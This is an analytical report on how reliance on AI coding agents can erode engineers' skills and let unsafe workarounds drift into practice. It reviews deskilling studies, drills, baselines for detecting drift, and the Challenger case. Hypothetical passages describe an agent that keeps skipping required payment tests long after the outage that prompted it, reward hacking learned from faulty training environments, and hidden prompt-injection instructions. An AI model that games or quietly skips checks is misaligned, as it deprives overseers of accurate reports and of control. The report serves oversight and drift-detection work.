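*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, reports the clearest experiment on coding. The researchers randomly divided 52 developers into two equal groups. All had used Python for more than a year, but none had used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks. Both groups could search the web, and one also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Neither group could use AI in the quiz that followed.

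The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17% difference. The gap was about three quarters of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.738, p = 0.01). The assistant did not make people significantly faster overall, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions.

The gap was largest in debugging and smallest in reading code. The typical developer with the assistant ran into one error during the tasks, compared with three for the typical developer without it. Some of those errors forced people to understand how Trio works. This fits the proposed mechanism well, although the comparison of question types was exploratory.

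More than half of the participants had at least seven years' coding experience, although news coverage described them as mostly junior. The result is therefore as much about experienced programmers learning something new as it is about beginners, and it does not show that anyone lost a skill they already had.

Shen and Tamkin quizzed people on their diagnostic knowledge of one library immediately after an hour's work. That knowledge would help in a surprise, but the quiz did not test whether people could reorganise their work when the library failed. The assistant they used is also old, and it answered questions instead of acting by itself. Shen and Tamkin reasonably expect agents to reduce learning further because agents require less participation from people, but their experiment did not test this.

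### Endoscopists with the AI switched off

Evidence of experienced people getting worse comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer).

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and switched it on for some dates and off for others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Endoscopists found an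 adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4% of the 648 later ones, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for factors including the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower in the later examinations.

Other changes may explain part of the drop. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. The endoscopists may have worked faster, but the study had no data on how long they spent looking. The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by chance.

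Another reason for caution is that the detection rate in examinations with AI was 25.3%, lower than the rate without AI before the software arrived. Randomised trials have found that such software raises detection by about eight percentage points on average, so if only unaided skill had declined, the software should have made up for at least some of the loss. The difference from the original rate could be due to chance, or the patients or working conditions could have changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

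A more recent trial in Norway followed the same 13 endoscopists before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,013 examinations and measured the share in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
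|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only clear change was that the less experienced group improved while they had AI. Once the analysis adjusted for differences between doctors, their odds of finding such a polyp after the AI was removed were almost the same as at the start, so the trial found no measurable gain or loss of skill. Their result is uncertain because three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The experienced group's confidence interval extends down to roughly 23%, so the trial does not rule out a loss as large as five percentage points.

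Both studies can be right. Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors who were still using AI on other days, whereas Pedersen and colleagues tested them after AI was no longer available. If regular use makes people look less carefully, they may recover once they know they are working without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest such a temporary effect. That recovery would not help a software team much, because an agent is likely to fail during ordinary use, when its engineers have had no time to readjust.

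Both studies measured routine skill. Finding growths takes judgement, but the endoscopist knows what to look for and repeats the same examination many times. Neither study tested how people handle a surprise, or whether a department can reorganise around one. There is also little evidence of a loss of even routine skill in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, found direct evidence of it only in the Polish study.

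### Giving up sooner and practising less

A person facing an unfamiliar fault has to keep working without knowing whether an answer exists. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 participants, in which AI help improved immediate results on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. When participants had to work without it afterwards, they did worse and were more likely to give up. Liu suggests that AI leads people to expect immediate answers. Persistence is closer to adaptive capacity than a detection rate is, and it is directly relevant to willingness to intervene. But these were short individual tasks, and a person may persist much longer when a live service is failing and colleagues are depending on them.

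In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles without AI, then with AI available on request, and then without it again. Making help cheaper led people to ask for it more often, and those who asked did worse in the final test. The paper associates weaker learning with help that replaced people's own reasoning. This experiment also measured skill at only one kind of task, but its before-and-after design is a useful model for a drill.

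Longer-term data show that AI use is associated with different outcomes for different people. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The researchers looked for a pattern in users' records that suggests AI is replacing practice. Users with more of this pattern improved more slowly, except those linked to teams for two elite competitions, the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) and the International Olympiad in Informatics. Among newer users who reached the ICPC, a larger shift towards the pattern was associated with better performance without AI. The researchers' explanation is that qualifying rounds admit people who learn from AI and exclude those who let it practise for them. Contest problems require more than routine skill, but contestants don't have to keep a service running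 while they solve them.

Professional developers report getting less of this practice. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), 95 software engineers completed two questionnaires six months apart. Most thought they were spending less time on the development tasks in the survey, with the largest decline in writing code. The balance shifted modestly towards checking. The study measured perceived time and did not test routine skill or adaptive capacity.

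A company's usual data will not show whether people are keeping their capacity to adapt either. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that it is much easier to see people applying existing skills in records of AI use than to see them acquiring new ones. A senior engineer who understands every change and a novice who understands none may merge the same number of changes each week. The paper claims only that the available records could not reveal whether AI is eroding learning on a large scale, not that this is already happening.

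### What people can gain

An agent can also increase what people can do, for example by freeing their attention. Bainbridge describes a 1981 study in which pilots reported planning in more depth with an autopilot when the aircraft itself had an emergency, presumably because they no longer had to fly it by hand. When the abnormal conditions were outside the aircraft, they reported planning in less depth, presumably because the autopilot was dealing with those conditions. An agent that handles familiar alerts while engineers investigate something new may help in the same way.

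The benefit depends on the workload. In another simulator study, an autopilot improved control in a complex cockpit, but people did better by hand when they had only one thing to control. In a third, a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then also had to check the computer.

People can also learn from AI if they use it for that purpose. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the developers with the assistant and grouped them by six patterns of use. Developers in three groups relied on the assistant to write or fix code, and these groups' average scores were between 24% and 39%. The other three groups averaged between 65% and 86%. In one of these, seven developers asked only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors. They were also faster than every group except the one that delegated everything. In another, two developers let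 the assistant write the code, then asked it questions until they understood the result. Each group had only two to seven members, and they chose their own approach, so the scores may differ because better learners asked better questions.

*Agents That Teach* (2026) proposes building this kind of learning into coding agents. It uses "knowledge debt" for the gap that grows when an agent changes code in ways the developer doesn't fully understand. A team could ask its agent to explain one unfamiliar repair a day, or to let the engineer predict the cause before it gives its diagnosis. We don't yet know whether these habits would improve how people respond to a surprise.

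Novices can handle more with help, as the Norwegian endoscopists did. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, everyone with the assistant finished the second task, while four of the 26 developers without it ran out of time. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment in which developers with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, completed a task 55.8% faster. Peng and colleagues saw promise for helping people enter software careers. More capable novices give a team more people to call on during a surprise, as long as the agent keeps working. If the surprise disables the agent, the novices lose this advantage just when the team needs them.

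Some skill losses are harmless. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz partly because anyone can look up a command's syntax. An analyst should identify the functions that people would have to take over and check the skills those functions require.

### Counting adjustments and running drills

The simplest check is a monthly count of the adjustments each person still makes. Incident records and session logs can show how many faults people diagnosed themselves, how many repairs they made by hand, and how often they corrected or stopped the agent. The count has to be per person because a team total would hide an uneven split. In the team with 30 remaining faults, two senior engineers might take 24, leaving the other three with two each.

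A low count shows where people now get little practice, but they may still have the skill. No study described here gives a minimum number of faults per month for keeping a skill, so the analyst needs a drill to check whether people still have it.

In an unassisted drill, engineers diagnose and repair a fault in a copy of the service without any AI. The team should run the first drill before deploying the agent, then repeat it every few months with different faults of similar difficulty. The analyst can compare experienced engineers with their own earlier results. Novices who have always worked with the agent have no results from before it was deployed, so the analyst should compare them with what the job requires.

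A team has to enforce the rule against AI during a drill, which it can do by disabling access. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the no-AI group used AI anyway, and about 25% did in the second, despite stricter warnings. The researchers then switched to another recruitment platform and checked compliance with screen recordings.

A drill on a randomly chosen day shows what people can do if the agent suddenly fails. Repeating it after two weeks without the agent would help distinguish between the explanations for the endoscopy results. If performance recovers quickly, people were probably out of the habit of looking closely. If it stays low, they need retraining.

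Some drills should leave the agent running with a plausible but wrong plan. The observer records whether anyone questions the plan, how long they take to do so, and whether the person on call has permission to stop the agent and work by hand. The observer should also record when people give up, because an average repair time that leaves out unfinished attempts would hide the effect Liu found.

Because nobody can simulate an unknown fault, Bainbridge suggests teaching general problem-solving strategies and simulating faults that the trainers know but the trainees don't. Bainbridge considers it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to think for themselves. Bainbridge also suggests a short period of hands-on control in every shift. For engineers, this could mean resolving the first few faults of the day themselves.

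Drills also provide practice, which can bias the results. If the same two volunteers take every drill, they will keep their skills while their colleagues' skills decline, so everyone on the rota should take a turn.

### Time to take over and cover for the agent

A skilled engineer may still take over too late. A takeover succeeds only if

t_notice + t_understand + t_act < t_available

where the terms on the left are the times needed to notice the problem, understand the state of the system and act. The time available runs from the start of the problem until serious harm. Suppose a faulty job will fill a database in 20 minutes. If the engineer needs five minutes to notice, 20 to understand what the agent has already tried and five to act, the takeover comes ten minutes too late.

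Measuring the three times separately shows what to change. A better alarm would save at most five minutes here, which is not enough. A running summary of the agent's actions might shorten the 20 minutes if the engineer can trust it. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where that is simple and cheap. When a failure happens too fast for any person to respond, the automatic response has to be reliable. If designers can't make it reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

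Hirose reached a related conclusion from a FRAM simulation of conditional driving automation, in which the car drives itself but may ask the driver to take over. The results suggested that drivers must stay involved in time-critical situations, even when the car does most of the driving. Similarly, an engineer who has followed an agent's work for the past hour should need less time to understand it than one who has been doing something else, and a drill can measure the difference.

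The last check is whether enough people are available when the agent isn't. Planners often estimate this from how fast people worked before the agent arrived, but that figure may be out of date. Suppose six alerts arrive each hour. Three engineers who each handle two an hour can just keep up. If drills show that they now handle only 1.5 each, their total falls to 4.5, and the queue grows by 1.5 alerts an hour even if nobody is working on the failure that disabled the agent. The team then needs a fourth engineer for the alerts and another person for the failure. An agreement to borrow people from another team helps only if they have access to the service and their team wouldn't lose the same agent at the same time.

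### Making competence a foreground function

Many FRAM models would not show this decline, because analysts usually treat staff competence as a background function. This is reasonable for a single outage, since an engineer's skill hardly changes in an hour. In his introductory slides, *FRAM*, Hollnagel (2017) asks analysts to characterise the variability of foreground functions in everyday and excessive cases. An analyst who studies a year of work with an agent should therefore move competence to the foreground, as Carlucci and colleagues did with policies and permissions when they studied drift.

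A suitable name is "to maintain the competence of staff". The table describes it for the team of five engineers.

| Aspect | Description | Function that supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Faults that people have resolved themselves, with the results | To resolve faults by hand |
| Resource | Time to practise | To plan the rota |
| Control | Drill results and the standard to reach | To run unassisted drills |
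| Time | Longest permitted gap between practice sessions | To set training policy |
| Output | Engineers who can diagnose and repair faults without the agent | – |

The Output is a Resource for "to resolve faults by hand", so the two functions form a loop. Resolving faults keeps people competent, which enables them to resolve more faults. The agent weakens this loop by reducing the number of faults that reach people.

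The model should represent attention and authority separately from competence, because training cannot restore them. The analyst can add a function, "to take over from the agent", with staff competence and free time as Resources and the necessary permissions as a Precondition. The rota function's Output supplies the time, and the policy function's Output supplies the permissions. Willingness to intervene is harder to represent. It depends partly on competence and partly on the instructions given to staff, which the analyst can record as a Control.

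The analyst can see the loss by comparing two instantiations. In the first month, competence is precise and on time, so whoever is on call can diagnose a hard fault before it does serious harm. After 18 months, drills might show that only the two senior engineers can still do this. The analyst would then mark the Output as imprecise and, on nights when neither of them is on call, as too late. Ordinary variations in all three functions combine if the agent hands over a hard fault on such a night and the engineer on call already has a queue of changes to review because of a release.

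The team can also use the model to decide where to intervene. Suppose it gives people 22 routine faults a month, a quarter of those the agent would have resolved. The engineers then handle 52 faults, about ten each, and the share of hard ones falls from 60% to 35%. At 20 minutes each, the extra faults take a little over seven hours a month, and the team can use later drills to check whether that is enough practice.

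## Detecting drift as agent workarounds accumulate

A team's everyday practice can also change slowly without anyone losing skill. Suppose the server that runs a project's payment tests is down one day. The coding agent skips those tests, reports this, and submits a change to the layout of a web page, which the reviewer sensibly accepts. Six months later, the server has long been working again, but the agent still skips the tests, even for a change that affects payments, and nobody asks why. Someone judging these changes one by one would probably object only to the last. To notice the trend sooner, an analyst has to compare current practice with practice from further back than last week.

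Safety researchers call such trends practical drift or normalisation of deviance. In practical drift, what people do slowly moves away from the written procedure. In normalisation of deviance, a group comes to accept as normal what it once treated as a warning or a breach. The two concepts come from studies of different disasters, and each requires different measurements.

### Practice that separates from procedure

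On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. In *Friendly Fire*, Scott Snook attributes the accident to practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". He concludes that everyone involved behaved much as theory would predict.

Leveson, Allen and Storey describe one such separation in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model of Accidents*. An AWACS, a radar aircraft whose crew tracked traffic in the no-fly zone, controlled both flights. One controller handled aircraft on their way to the zone and was supposed to hand them over to a second when they entered it. Crews had stopped doing this with helicopters, probably because helicopters usually stayed near the edge of the zone for a short time and two handovers seemed a waste of effort.

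The practice looked safe until the helicopters flew far inside the zone. The first controller thought they were still near the edge, and the second did not know they were there. Similarly, an agent's habit of skipping payment tests does no harm while the agent is editing page layouts, but becomes dangerous when its work changes.

Snook attributes the missing handover to a failed computer terminal, which disrupted communication between the two controllers. Leveson and colleagues object that crews normally kept helicopters with the first controller even when the controllers sat side by side. If they are right, repairing the terminal would have left the dangerous practice in place.

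Sometimes the work changes but nobody updates the procedure. After the mission in Iraq changed in September 1991, the task force altered its organisation but not its operations plan. It also abolished the post that coordinated the helicopters' headquarters with the air force's, and set up no other channel. A team does something similar when it gives an agent new kinds of work without updating its instructions.

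### What a group comes to accept as normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalisation of deviance from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings failed in a booster rocket. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan recalls that she found from the documents that NASA had a clear decision process and consistently followed it, although she had expected to find managers who had broken the rules.

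The shuttle's design allowed for no damage to the seals, but *Rasmussen and practical drift* reports damage on 14 of the 24 earlier flights. After the first case, engineers concluded that the joint could tolerate the damage. Vaughan's *System Effects* explains why later cases didn't change their minds. A flight with damage was often followed by one with less or none, so the problem seemed to be under control. More serious damage occurred in circumstances so unusual that they seemed unlikely to recur. Eventually damage was so common that engineers took it as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted.

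The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) compares NASA's record of past flights to an elastic waistband that stretched to hold ever larger departures from the design. In January 1985, after a shuttle spent three exceptionally cold nights on the launch pad, hot gas passed the first seal and reached the second. Engineers first saw this as a strong warning, then reclassified it as a weak one. A year later they advised against launching Challenger below 53°F (12°C), but they had no test data on how cold affected the damage. Managers overruled them, and the temperature at launch was 36°F (2°C).

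The Board found the same process in the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, when foam from the fuel tank struck a wing. This is weaker confirmation than an independent finding would be, because Vaughan largely wrote the chapter of its report that covers this, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006).

Practical drift and normalisation of deviance can occur separately. NASA, for example, followed its procedures while accepting worse and worse damage. An agent that stops running the payment tests required by a written rule shows practical drift, even if nobody has noticed. If it reports every skipped test and reviewers stop asking why, they have normalised the deviance. The team may then delete the rule because nobody follows it. An auditor comparing practice with procedure would then find no gap, although the payment code would be no better tested.

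### What carries a workaround between sessions

An agent that starts each session afresh can't form a habit the way a person does, so something outside the session has to carry the workaround forward. The table lists six things that could do this for the skipped payment tests.

| Carrier | How the workaround could return | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Memory files | The agent saves a note that the test server is unreliable, and reads it next time | Agents do reuse saved notes; Rath's drift through memory is simulated |
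| Instruction files | A developer adds an exception for the outage, and nobody deletes it | Agents read these files by design; the build-up of exceptions is an inference |
| Generated code and tests | Later sessions copy a script that marks the tests as optional | Conjecture, as with codebase saturation |
| Standing permissions | A developer lets the agent submit changes without asking each time | Documented in field data |
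| Retraining | A new model version learns from sessions in which skipping tests earned a reward | Documented for Anthropic's faulty training environments; conjecture for a team's own workarounds |
| People who stop objecting | Reviewers no longer ask about missing tests | Documented in an experiment, within single sessions |

For several carriers, the evidence that they can pass workarounds to an agent is much stronger than the evidence that workarounds accumulate in them. For example, an engineer can confirm from a session log that the agent read an instruction file, but this doesn't show that exceptions build up in such files faster than people remove them.

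A team can test carriers by removing them one at a time. For example, if the agent skips the payment tests in 12 of 20 runs with its usual memory file but in only one of 20 with an empty one, the memory file is clearly a carrier. If the agent skips the tests equally often either way, the analyst can restore the original instructions and then try a copy of the code from before the outage. Using the same model version throughout rules out retraining as the cause of any difference.

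Permissions can build up through a deliberate routine. *Permission prompts*, a guide to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, describes a tool that searches past sessions for safe commands that repeatedly required approval, then suggests a list of them for the agent to run without asking. The guide recommends repeating this every few weeks. Adding permissions this way is reasonable for commands that only list files, but a team that does it regularly also needs to review regularly which permissions to withdraw.

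### A simulation of agent drift

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes a way to measure gradual change in groups of agents that work together. All of the paper's figures come from simulation. Rath modelled 847 workflows in business automation, finance and compliance, with a median of 127 interactions each. The first 20 interactions of each workflow served as its baseline.

An index from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability, combines twelve measures, including how similar the agents' answers remain, which tools they use, how well they coordinate and how often a person has to correct them. The proposed alarm sounds when the index is below 0.75 in three successive windows of 50 interactions.

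In the simulation, the index fell below 0.85 after a median of 73 interactions. Stable systems succeeded at 87.3% of tasks and drifted ones at 50.6%, while human interventions per task rose from 0.31 to 0.98. These numbers result from how Rath set up the simulation, so they can't be used to estimate how often real agents drift. The paper's discussion of its limitations mentions observation windows of up to 18 months, but those months were also simulated.

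The comparison is also partly circular. The index counts human interventions, so systems that score badly will tend to need more interventions.

The paper is more useful as a source of hypotheses. Rath suggests that an agent's outputs become its later inputs through memory and conversation history, so a small bias can reinforce itself. But in the simulation, systems with a separate long-term memory remained more stable than those that relied on conversation history alone. Both effects could occur in real agents, because a memory file can preserve the original practice as well as a workaround. Rath also simulated giving agents examples of their work from the baseline period, which reduced drift by about 70%. A team could test this on a real agent by saving a few good early runs, then comparing later sessions with and without them.

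### Trust that grows because nothing went wrong

In a December 2025 essay, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applies Vaughan's idea to companies that rely on AI. Willison (2025) quotes and endorses the essay in a piece of the same name. Rehberger argues that a language model will not follow instructions consistently, especially if an attacker has hidden instructions in the text it reads. Companies nevertheless let its output trigger consequential actions. This usually goes well, so they gradually reduce or drop human oversight. He thinks they mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security.

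If one session in a hundred caused an incident, a team would still have a 5% chance of getting through 300 sessions without one (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A team with 300 clean sessions therefore can't rule out a rate of nearly 1%, which would mean about ten incidents in the next thousand sessions. Its record is even less useful for judging the risk from attackers who haven't tried yet.

Vaughan found that deviance became normal at NASA even though people there followed the safety protocols. This is more troubling than Willison's summary of normalisation of deviance, in which organisations get away with ignoring protocols, because it means a company can hold every review its rules require and still come to accept more risk than it should.

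The obvious objection to Rehberger is that growing trust may be deserved. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on a study of Claude Code that Anthropic published in February 2026. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often. The study's text, which The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces, suggests that trust builds steadily, but also notes that some users may have been changing the default settings to suit their preferences. Anthropic's researchers think people still give the models less freedom than they can handle. If so, much of the increase could be people learning correctly from experience.

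Later figures fit Rehberger's argument better. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let the agent run certain shell commands without asking, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some rules allowed any command. Many more allowed anything run through a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere.

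A standing rule stays in place until someone removes it, so the share of users with one can rise even if people write new rules at a steady or falling rate. The figure shows that exceptions accumulate, but it isn't evidence that people are becoming more careless or that the exceptions do harm.

In an experiment that comes closer to measuring carelessness, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. The commands had not become safer, so the evidence did not justify this drop.

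Anthropic published these results to support making an automated check the default instead of manual approval, so it had an interest in showing how poorly people perform. The testers were also not working on their own projects. The decline shows habituation within single sessions, and an analyst can only suppose that something similar happens over months. Even at the start, the testers missed more than four in five dangerous commands, a problem that preventing drift would not have fixed.

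### Comparing with a baseline that stays put

Suppose an agent skips 5% of the required checks in the first week of monitoring, week 0, and the share then rises by one percentage point a week. An alarm sounds when the share is at least three points above the comparison figure.

| Week | Checks skipped | Change from the previous week | Change from week 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | – | – |
| 1 | 6% | 1 point | 1 point |
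| 2 | 7% | 1 point | 2 points |
| 3 | 8% | 1 point | 3 points: alarm |
| 52 | 57% | 1 point | 52 points |

Comparing each week with the previous one never triggers the alarm, even after a year, by which time the agent skips more than half the checks, whereas a comparison with the fixed baseline triggers it in week three. Using the average of the previous four weeks also fails, because that average trails a steady rise of one point a week by only 2.5 points. Both moving comparisons would miss the growth in standing permissions that Anthropic reported, which was about a point a week.

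A fixed baseline can produce false alarms. If the agent has 200 checks to run each week and the true rate stays at 5%, the observed rate will still reach 8% by chance in about one week in 23. Requiring two high weeks in a row makes a false alarm much less likely, and in the example it delays the real alarm only until week four. The baseline should cover several weeks of work that the team has examined and found acceptable, because an agent may have been working badly from the start.

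Another option is the Drift Detection Method, which monitors data streams and is implemented in irithyll_core's *ddm.rs*. It compares the running error rate with the lowest level that rate has reached, allowing for random variation, so a bad month doesn't raise the baseline. But the running rate averages all the weeks since monitoring began, so it rises only half as fast as the weekly rate. In the example, it would take six weeks to rise by three points.

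People can also loosen the baseline. If the team resets it after every alarm, the alarm will sound every three weeks while the rate keeps climbing. NASA's baseline shifted in the same way, though NASA had no alarm. A new baseline is justified when the old figures are no longer comparable, for example after a model upgrade or when an automated check replaces manual approval. The analyst should record who made the decision and why, and continue to report the total change since the first baseline.

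The rate of skipped checks also has to be measured against the original list of required checks. Suppose the agent always skips two of 20 checks, a rate of 10%. If the team removes those two from the list and measures against the shorter one, the rate falls to zero even though the agent's behavior hasn't changed. In a FRAM model, the analyst can similarly save the first instantiation and compare each later one with it, so that the loss of a coupling remains visible a year later.

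Skipped checks measure practical drift. To see what people have come to accept, the analyst can count how often reviewers question a reported exception, again compared with a fixed baseline. Anthropic's experiment changed only the text of the request that the testers saw, so approving it never ran anything dangerous. A team could occasionally test its own staff directly in the same way, with their general consent, and track the share of altered requests they refuse.

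### Departures that correct a bad procedure

A rising number of deviations from procedure is a reason to investigate, but it may turn out to be good news. *Rasmussen and practical drift* quotes the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, who argues that as many deviations may precede safe outcomes as precede accidents. It also quotes Hollnagel's view that variable performance normally leads to "a drift to success".

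The friendly-fire case includes departures of this kind. The AWACS crews lacked written guidance on controlling helicopters in the no-fly zone, so they had to adapt what they did for other aircraft. The leader of an F-16 squadron made a special effort to obtain the helicopters' flight schedules because his pilots sometimes flew low enough to encounter the helicopters. If the F-15 squadron had done the same, its pilots would have had a much better chance of recognising the helicopters they saw.

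But the F-16 leader's useful workaround also did harm, because it hid a gap elsewhere. The commander of the whole task force saw the helicopter schedules at F-16 briefings and assumed that every squadron received them.

The helicopters' radio frequency is a similar case. The helicopters stayed on the frequency for aircraft on their way to the zone because their radios lacked the fighters' anti-jamming technology, and the commander had heard this described as a safety measure. Nobody adjusted the F-15 pilots' procedures to match. Both departures had sensible reasons, but became dangerous because people elsewhere assumed the work was being done differently. Telling the others about such departures would have extended the F-16 pilots' protection, which a ban would have removed.

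### Reviewing, adopting and removing workarounds

A team therefore needs to decide what to do about each workaround before it becomes established through repetition. The team could follow the routine below once a month, and also after an alarm or a change of model.

1. **Collect.** Compare session logs with the written procedure and list every repeated departure, with the date it began. Include standing permissions and exceptions in the instruction files, even if nobody has used them lately.
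2. **Find the reason.** Identify the condition that made the departure useful, and check whether it still holds. If nobody can find one, repeat the run to see whether the departure is random variation.
3. **Judge it.** Apply the five criteria for a single departure, and ask the people who use the Output whether they know about it.
4. **Decide.** Adopt the workaround, remove it, or allow it until a stated date.
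5. **Carry out the decision everywhere.** Change each carrier that could bring the old practice back.
6. **Check the result.** Run the agent in fresh sessions and compare its behaviour with the original baseline.

In the example, the payment server is working again, so the team should remove the workaround. They should correct the instruction file, along with the memory file if it still describes the server as unreliable and any script that still marks the tests as optional. Reviewers also need to know that a missing test is again a reason to reject a change. A final check of 59 fresh sessions would very probably reveal the workaround if it persists in one session in twenty.

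Another workaround may be worth adopting. Suppose the procedure requires the full test suite for every change, and the agent skips it when it has only corrected spelling in the documentation. The suite can't detect a spelling mistake, so running it wastes an hour each time. The team should rewrite the rule to exempt changes that affect only documentation files, then tell whoever releases the software that a passing mark no longer always means a full test run. Once the exemption has a written limit, an analyst can detect when the agent starts applying it to other files.

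Temporary permission is the riskiest decision because it is so easy to renew. After a large piece of foam struck one of a shuttle's boosters in October 2002, NASA managers set a deadline for correcting the problem, then postponed it until after the flight on which Columbia was lost. An exception for an agent should therefore expire automatically. If the team wants to renew it, somebody should have to justify it again against the original standard, without relying only on the fact that nothing went wrong last month.

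The reviewers should also look at the whole list together, because correlated control drift develops from combinations of exceptions. NASA's engineers examined each case of foam or seal damage separately, and each decision seemed correct on its own. A team might reasonably let the agent skip payment tests during an outage, submit small changes without approval, and rely on AI review for those changes. With all three exceptions in force, a small but harmful change to the payment code could reach customers without any test or human review.

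The choice of reviewer affects whether the routine works. At NASA, senior officials and safety staff depended on the project groups for information, a condition Vaughan calls structural secrecy. Everyone knew about the damage, but the people responsible for oversight heard about it together with the conclusion that it was acceptable. NASA's internal safety organisation could not run its own tests, and the external panel was independent but visited infrequently. At least one reviewer of an agent's workarounds should therefore come from outside the team, read a sample of the raw session logs, and be able to rerun the agent without the team's permission.

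## Deciding how much latitude to give an agent

A monthly review deals with workarounds after an agent has started using them, but a team can also decide beforehand how much latitude the agent has, meaning which choices it may make without asking anyone. Suppose a shop's agent loads suppliers' price lists into the online catalogue every night, and one night a supplier renames the "price" column "unit cost". The agent could stop and wait for a person, treat "unit cost" as the price and publish the new prices, or make the same match but hold the prices until someone has checked them.

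In a FRAM model, the policy function sets most of an agent's latitude, so an analyst studying latitude should describe that function in detail.

### Control and guided adaptability

Safety researchers have long had a similar disagreement about people. *Safety II professionals* (Provan, Woods and colleagues, 2020) contrasts two ways of managing safety. Under centralised control, an organisation assumes its plan for the work is largely complete. It analyses the hazards, sets rules and safeguards, and checks that people conform. Under guided adaptability, it assumes that every plan has gaps and that people will adjust to them, so it tries to make those adjustments safe. It anticipates where trouble could start, keeps resources in reserve, shares information between departments and studies how people actually do the work.

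Provan and colleagues favour guided adaptability, but they build it on control and don't propose abolishing rules. They argue that people still adapt under pressure to conform, and that this pressure widens the gap between work-as-imagined and work-as-done. They support their case with theory and earlier studies, not a trial comparing organisations.

They also write that "people, and only people" can adapt to a changing world, so applying their approach to an agent goes further than they do. An employer can encourage good judgement by assuring staff that nobody will punish them for using it. A team using an agent has to rely instead on the limits and information it gives the agent, and on evidence of how the agent behaves.

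### The case for fixed steps

When the work rarely changes, fixed steps are hard to improve on. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues, 2026) compared a script with an agent at downloading the breast-scan reports of 69 patients from a laboratory's website. The script decided correctly whether to download an exam 98.9% of the time, and the agent 96.5%. The script took 16 seconds per patient and cost 3 cents per report, while the agent took 207 seconds and cost 19 cents.

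The agent used a small model from 2025, and a current model might be more accurate. It would probably still be slower and more expensive than a script, because it has to interpret each page. But the website was stable during the study, so Schulz and colleagues did not test the agent on a changing website, where it should have the advantage.

A fixed workflow can also rule out some kinds of harm. *Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store* (2026) argues that robustness comes from a rigorous engineering process, and that an agent improvising a plan under time pressure cannot replace that process, however capable its model. For example, a properly engineered workflow for booking hotels cannot delete the user's files. Building such a workflow takes much longer than improvising a plan, so the proposal depends on many people being able to reuse each one. The paper presents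 this as a hypothesis.

Fixed steps can fail when their inputs change. A workflow that looks for a column called "price" will stop when the column is renamed, or perhaps load nothing and report success. In Microsoft's cloud network, a fixed procedure failed after a firmware update changed the format of the command output it depended on. Somebody has to extend the workflow for each new variation or handle the exceptions by hand.

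### The case for room to adjust

GitHub Next's *Agency is the New Resilience* makes the opposite case, arguing that agents take unpredictable paths because their surroundings are unpredictable, and that doing so helps them reach their goal. An agent asked for its user's graduation date might search old emails, then calendar invitations, then photographs, without instructions for any of these steps. The shop's agent could similarly compare the "unit cost" column with last week's prices, see that they match, and finish the job overnight.

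The essay goes too far in claiming that agents will predictably reach their goal. It offers no measurements, and many agents in ImpasseBench ran out of steps without making progress. Even when an agent reaches the goal, its route may be unacceptable.

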